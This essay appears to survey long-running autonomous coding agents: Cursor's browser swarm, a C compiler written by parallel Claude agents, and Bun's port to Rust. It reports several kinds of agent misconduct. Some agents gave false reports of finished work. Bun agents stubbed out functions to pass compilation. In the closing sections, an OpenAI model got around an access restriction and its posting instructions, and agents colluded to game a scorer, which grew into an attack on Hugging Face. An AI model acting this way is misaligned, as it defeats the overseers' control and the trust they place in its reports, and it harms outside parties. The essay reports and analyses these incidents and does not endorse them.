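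Adding agents didn't help at first. When 20 agents with equal status coordinated through a shared file, they spent most of their time waiting for access to it and did the work of two or three. They also avoided hard tasks. Lin then put one agent in charge of planning, delegating, reviewing and merging. It paused at random, refused to hand out more than a few narrow tasks and claimed the work was finished when it wasn't. Lin thinks it had too many jobs at once.

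In the design that worked, planners divide the project into tasks and write no code. Each worker gets one task and no information about the larger project, works on its own copy of the code, and sends back a report when it is done. To limit drift, Lin had earlier told agents to rewrite their notes often instead of adding to them, and to challenge their assumptions.

The system then ran for about a week and made about 10 million tool calls. Lin explains in Willison's interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026) that the harness let people stop a run but not steer it. But people had split the browser into separate streams of work before the run started, and Lin rewrote the instructions between runs.

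Lin gives no typical session length, but a screenshot in the interview allows an estimate. After 46 hours, one machine had nine planners, 111 tasks under way and 232 finished. If the number of workers was constant, a task took roughly 15 to 22 hours, depending on how one counts the unfinished ones. The models had produced about 514 million tokens, or 1.5 million per task, more than even a million-token context window holds. A typical worker therefore probably kept to one task through several summaries of its own history.

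The browser got mixed reviews. emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) pointed to dozens of compiler errors and to changes merged while automatic checks were failing. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, was able to build and run the browser once Cursor had added instructions. In the interview, it loaded Wikipedia and CNN a little slowly. The agents had switched JavaScript off because the JavaScript engine wasn't ready.

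A programmer known as embedding-shapes, annoyed by the publicity around Cursor's browser, spent three days directing a single agent to build another one. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, calls the result really impressive. The new browser has 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in Cursor's. The two browsers don't do the same things, but the comparison suggests that much of the swarm's code was unnecessary, and it shows how much a person can add by directing one agent.

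Cursor's longest project was converting its own product from one web framework to another. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the work took over three weeks and passed early checks but still needed careful review. He told Willison that no run had lasted much longer than a week, so the conversion presumably took several runs.

### A C compiler from 2,000 sessions

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a compiler for the programming language C. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a setup with no planners. Each agent started in an empty container, read the project's progress files, claimed a task, did it and merged the result. A script then started a new session with no memory of the last one.

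Sixteen agents working without a break for two weeks would total 5,376 hours, an average of under three hours for each of the nearly 2,000 sessions. A session produced about 70,000 tokens on average, around a twentieth of what a Cursor task used.

Carlini did a good deal of work on the agents' environment, though he didn't tell them what to do next. When the agents started compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini wrote a new test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with Claude's compiler, so each agent had different bugs to work on. He also found that agents would spend hours running tests if left alone, so he added an option to run only a small sample.

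The finished compiler has 100,000 lines, cost just under $20,000 and passes 99% of the tests in most test suites. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed it and compared it to a competent textbook implementation, according to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*. The programs it compiles run more slowly than those GCC produces with every optimisation switched off. It also relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because the agents couldn't make their own version small enough. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model.

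### Bun's move to Rust

Bun is a popular set of tools for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the port, which ran from 3 to 14 May and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

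The original had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. Sumner spent three hours with Claude writing a guide to the translation and tried it on three files before starting on the rest. He then ran about 50 workflows. Each was a loop in which one agent made a change, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers had separate context windows because, in Sumner's view, an agent tends to favor accepting code it has written.

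The agents wrote 690 million tokens and made 6,778 commits (saved sets of changes), or about 100,000 tokens per commit. The author, the reviewers and the fixer shared those tokens, so individual sessions were probably short.

Two minutes into the main run, agents began undoing one another's work with careless commands, and Sumner changed their instructions. Later, he asked them to get each part of the program to compile, and they replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. This was a kind of goal drift, as the agents put getting the code to compile ahead of making the program work. They also wrote long comments defending such workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

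Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. All the tests eventually passed on all three operating systems, and Sumner checked by hand that none were being skipped. He estimates the job would have taken three engineers about a year. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

Outsiders can confirm that the result works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's Claude Code program, which runs on Bun. Prisma, a company that uses the new version to host applications, says the move helped but the code still needs auditing and rework. Anthropic reports that individual developers at the company migrated ten code packages within a month, so the method wasn't limited to Bun.

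### What a test supplies that a shop lacks

These agents also had false beliefs, but evidence contradicted them much sooner. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Haiku maintained for 77 simulated days that a supplier had cheated it, although the goods were in the storeroom. A compiler usually reports an error within minutes and identifies the file and line. Its output doesn't depend on the agent's notes, whereas the critic in Claude's Pokémon harness apparently shared the notes it was meant to check. A failing test also keeps failing until someone fixes the fault, so a new session finds the problem even if the previous one recorded a success.

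A simple model shows why the speed of correction matters so much. Suppose agents introduce *a* errors an hour and repair a share *c* of the outstanding ones in the same time. The number of errors then settles at

*E* = *a* / *c*

In a hypothetical project that gains ten errors an hour, repairing half of the outstanding errors each hour would keep the total at about 20. Without repairs, the project would have 1,680 errors after a week. Cursor's run seems to have behaved like the first case. Lin says the error rate stayed small and steady. He also says that when he had required every change to be perfect, agents left their own tasks and all tried to fix the same small mistakes.

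Tests correct an agent's mistaken beliefs only where they cover them. One Bun agent used a placeholder value of 64 and commented that a later phase would supply the real one. Nobody replaced it, and no test caught the error. The placeholder cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded that limit. Similarly, Luna's attendance policy sat unread in its notes while a clerk kept arriving late.

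Cursor's agents also couldn't learn from tests which parts of a browser mattered. Lin had asked them to implement the official specifications, and they worked extensively on features that hardly anyone uses. A shopkeeper has to judge what matters every day. Sales figures eventually reveal the answer, but slowly, and they have many possible explanations.

### One agent or many short sessions

Carlini's project required very little long-term coherence from any one agent. No agent needed to remember anything beyond its own session of a few hours, and the list of failing tests served as the plan. In Sumner's project, Sumner himself decided that the agents would first translate everything, then fix 16,000 compiler errors, then work through the tests. Short sessions may also have helped by clearing each agent's mistakes from its context before it could start imitating them, as laboratory work on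 self-conditioning would predict.

If the estimate of 15 hours or more per task is about right, Cursor's workers are better evidence that a single agent can stay coherent. Cursor's planners also had to keep track of a large part of the project. But Lin wrote in January that the system needed periodic fresh starts "to combat drift and tunnel vision".

The arrangement explains only part of the success, because weaker models did worse on the same goals. Carlini gave the compiler project to each model in the Claude 4 series. Early Opus 4 models barely produced a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Lin found that GPT-5.2 stayed focused over long runs, while Opus 4.5 stopped early and took shortcuts. Neither reports using the same harness for every model, so the size of the difference between models is uncertain.

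The AI Village also had many agents and long-lived notes, but its agents spent days on lists and documents that didn't exist. They shared a chat, where any false claim could go uncorrected, while the coding agents shared a program, which tends to fail when it contains an error.

### When agents persist in something nobody assigned

An agent that pursues a goal for a long time may still break the limits set for it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry.

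In one test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post the results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model worked for an hour to get past a restriction on outside access, then submitted them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on the submission. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model, and later restored it with monitoring that covers whole runs rather than single actions.

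Forgetting may explain part of this. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed within its limits for longer. If so, the models forgot their limits but kept their goal, which is worse than forgetting both. But forgetting can't explain everything, because in another incident the model's reasoning included a statement that it was deliberately avoiding a check.

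A larger case came to light the same month. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, many of them unintentionally impossible, and some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents cooperated from 8 July to obtain passing scores without doing the tasks as intended. The attack grew out of this effort on 11 July, and about 700 agents joined it. It wound down on 12 July after many of their runs ended, so there is little sign that the agents abandoned their goal.

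The agents seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that this was the motive they gave most often in their reasoning, ahead of finding solutions to particular tasks. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignments. Most of the activity came from what OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model", and roughly 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol.

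The effort also rested partly on a false belief that the scorer would reject answers obtained in an unintended way. The agents had concluded this from reading the paper describing the test, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never implemented such a check. Hundreds of agents therefore worked for days on a problem that didn't exist. Unlike the stuck agents in Vending-Bench, they had decent grounds for their belief, and it never distracted them from their goal.

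Like the software projects, the episode is weak evidence about a single agent's coherence. OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so many participants can have been present for a day or two at most, and the purpose outlasted them because they shared it. The counts are also approximate, because the investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which they call often unreliable. Still, sustained deception in simulated markets had already suggested that agents could pursue a bad aim for a long time, and in this episode the target was a real company.

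### How often people still step in

Agents seem less independent in everyday research work at OpenAI. In September 2026, the company reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully in the previous six months. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, as with METR's time horizon, not how long the agent ran.

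A researcher may intervene because the agent is failing, because the result is urgent, or because they have changed their mind, and OpenAI's figures don't separate these cases. But OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on more complex tasks, and reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. Cursor's agents had no interventions partly because the harness made them impossible. Research also has fewer tests than programming that settle whether a result is right, so the people who intervene may be doing some of the checking that a compiler did for Cursor's agents.
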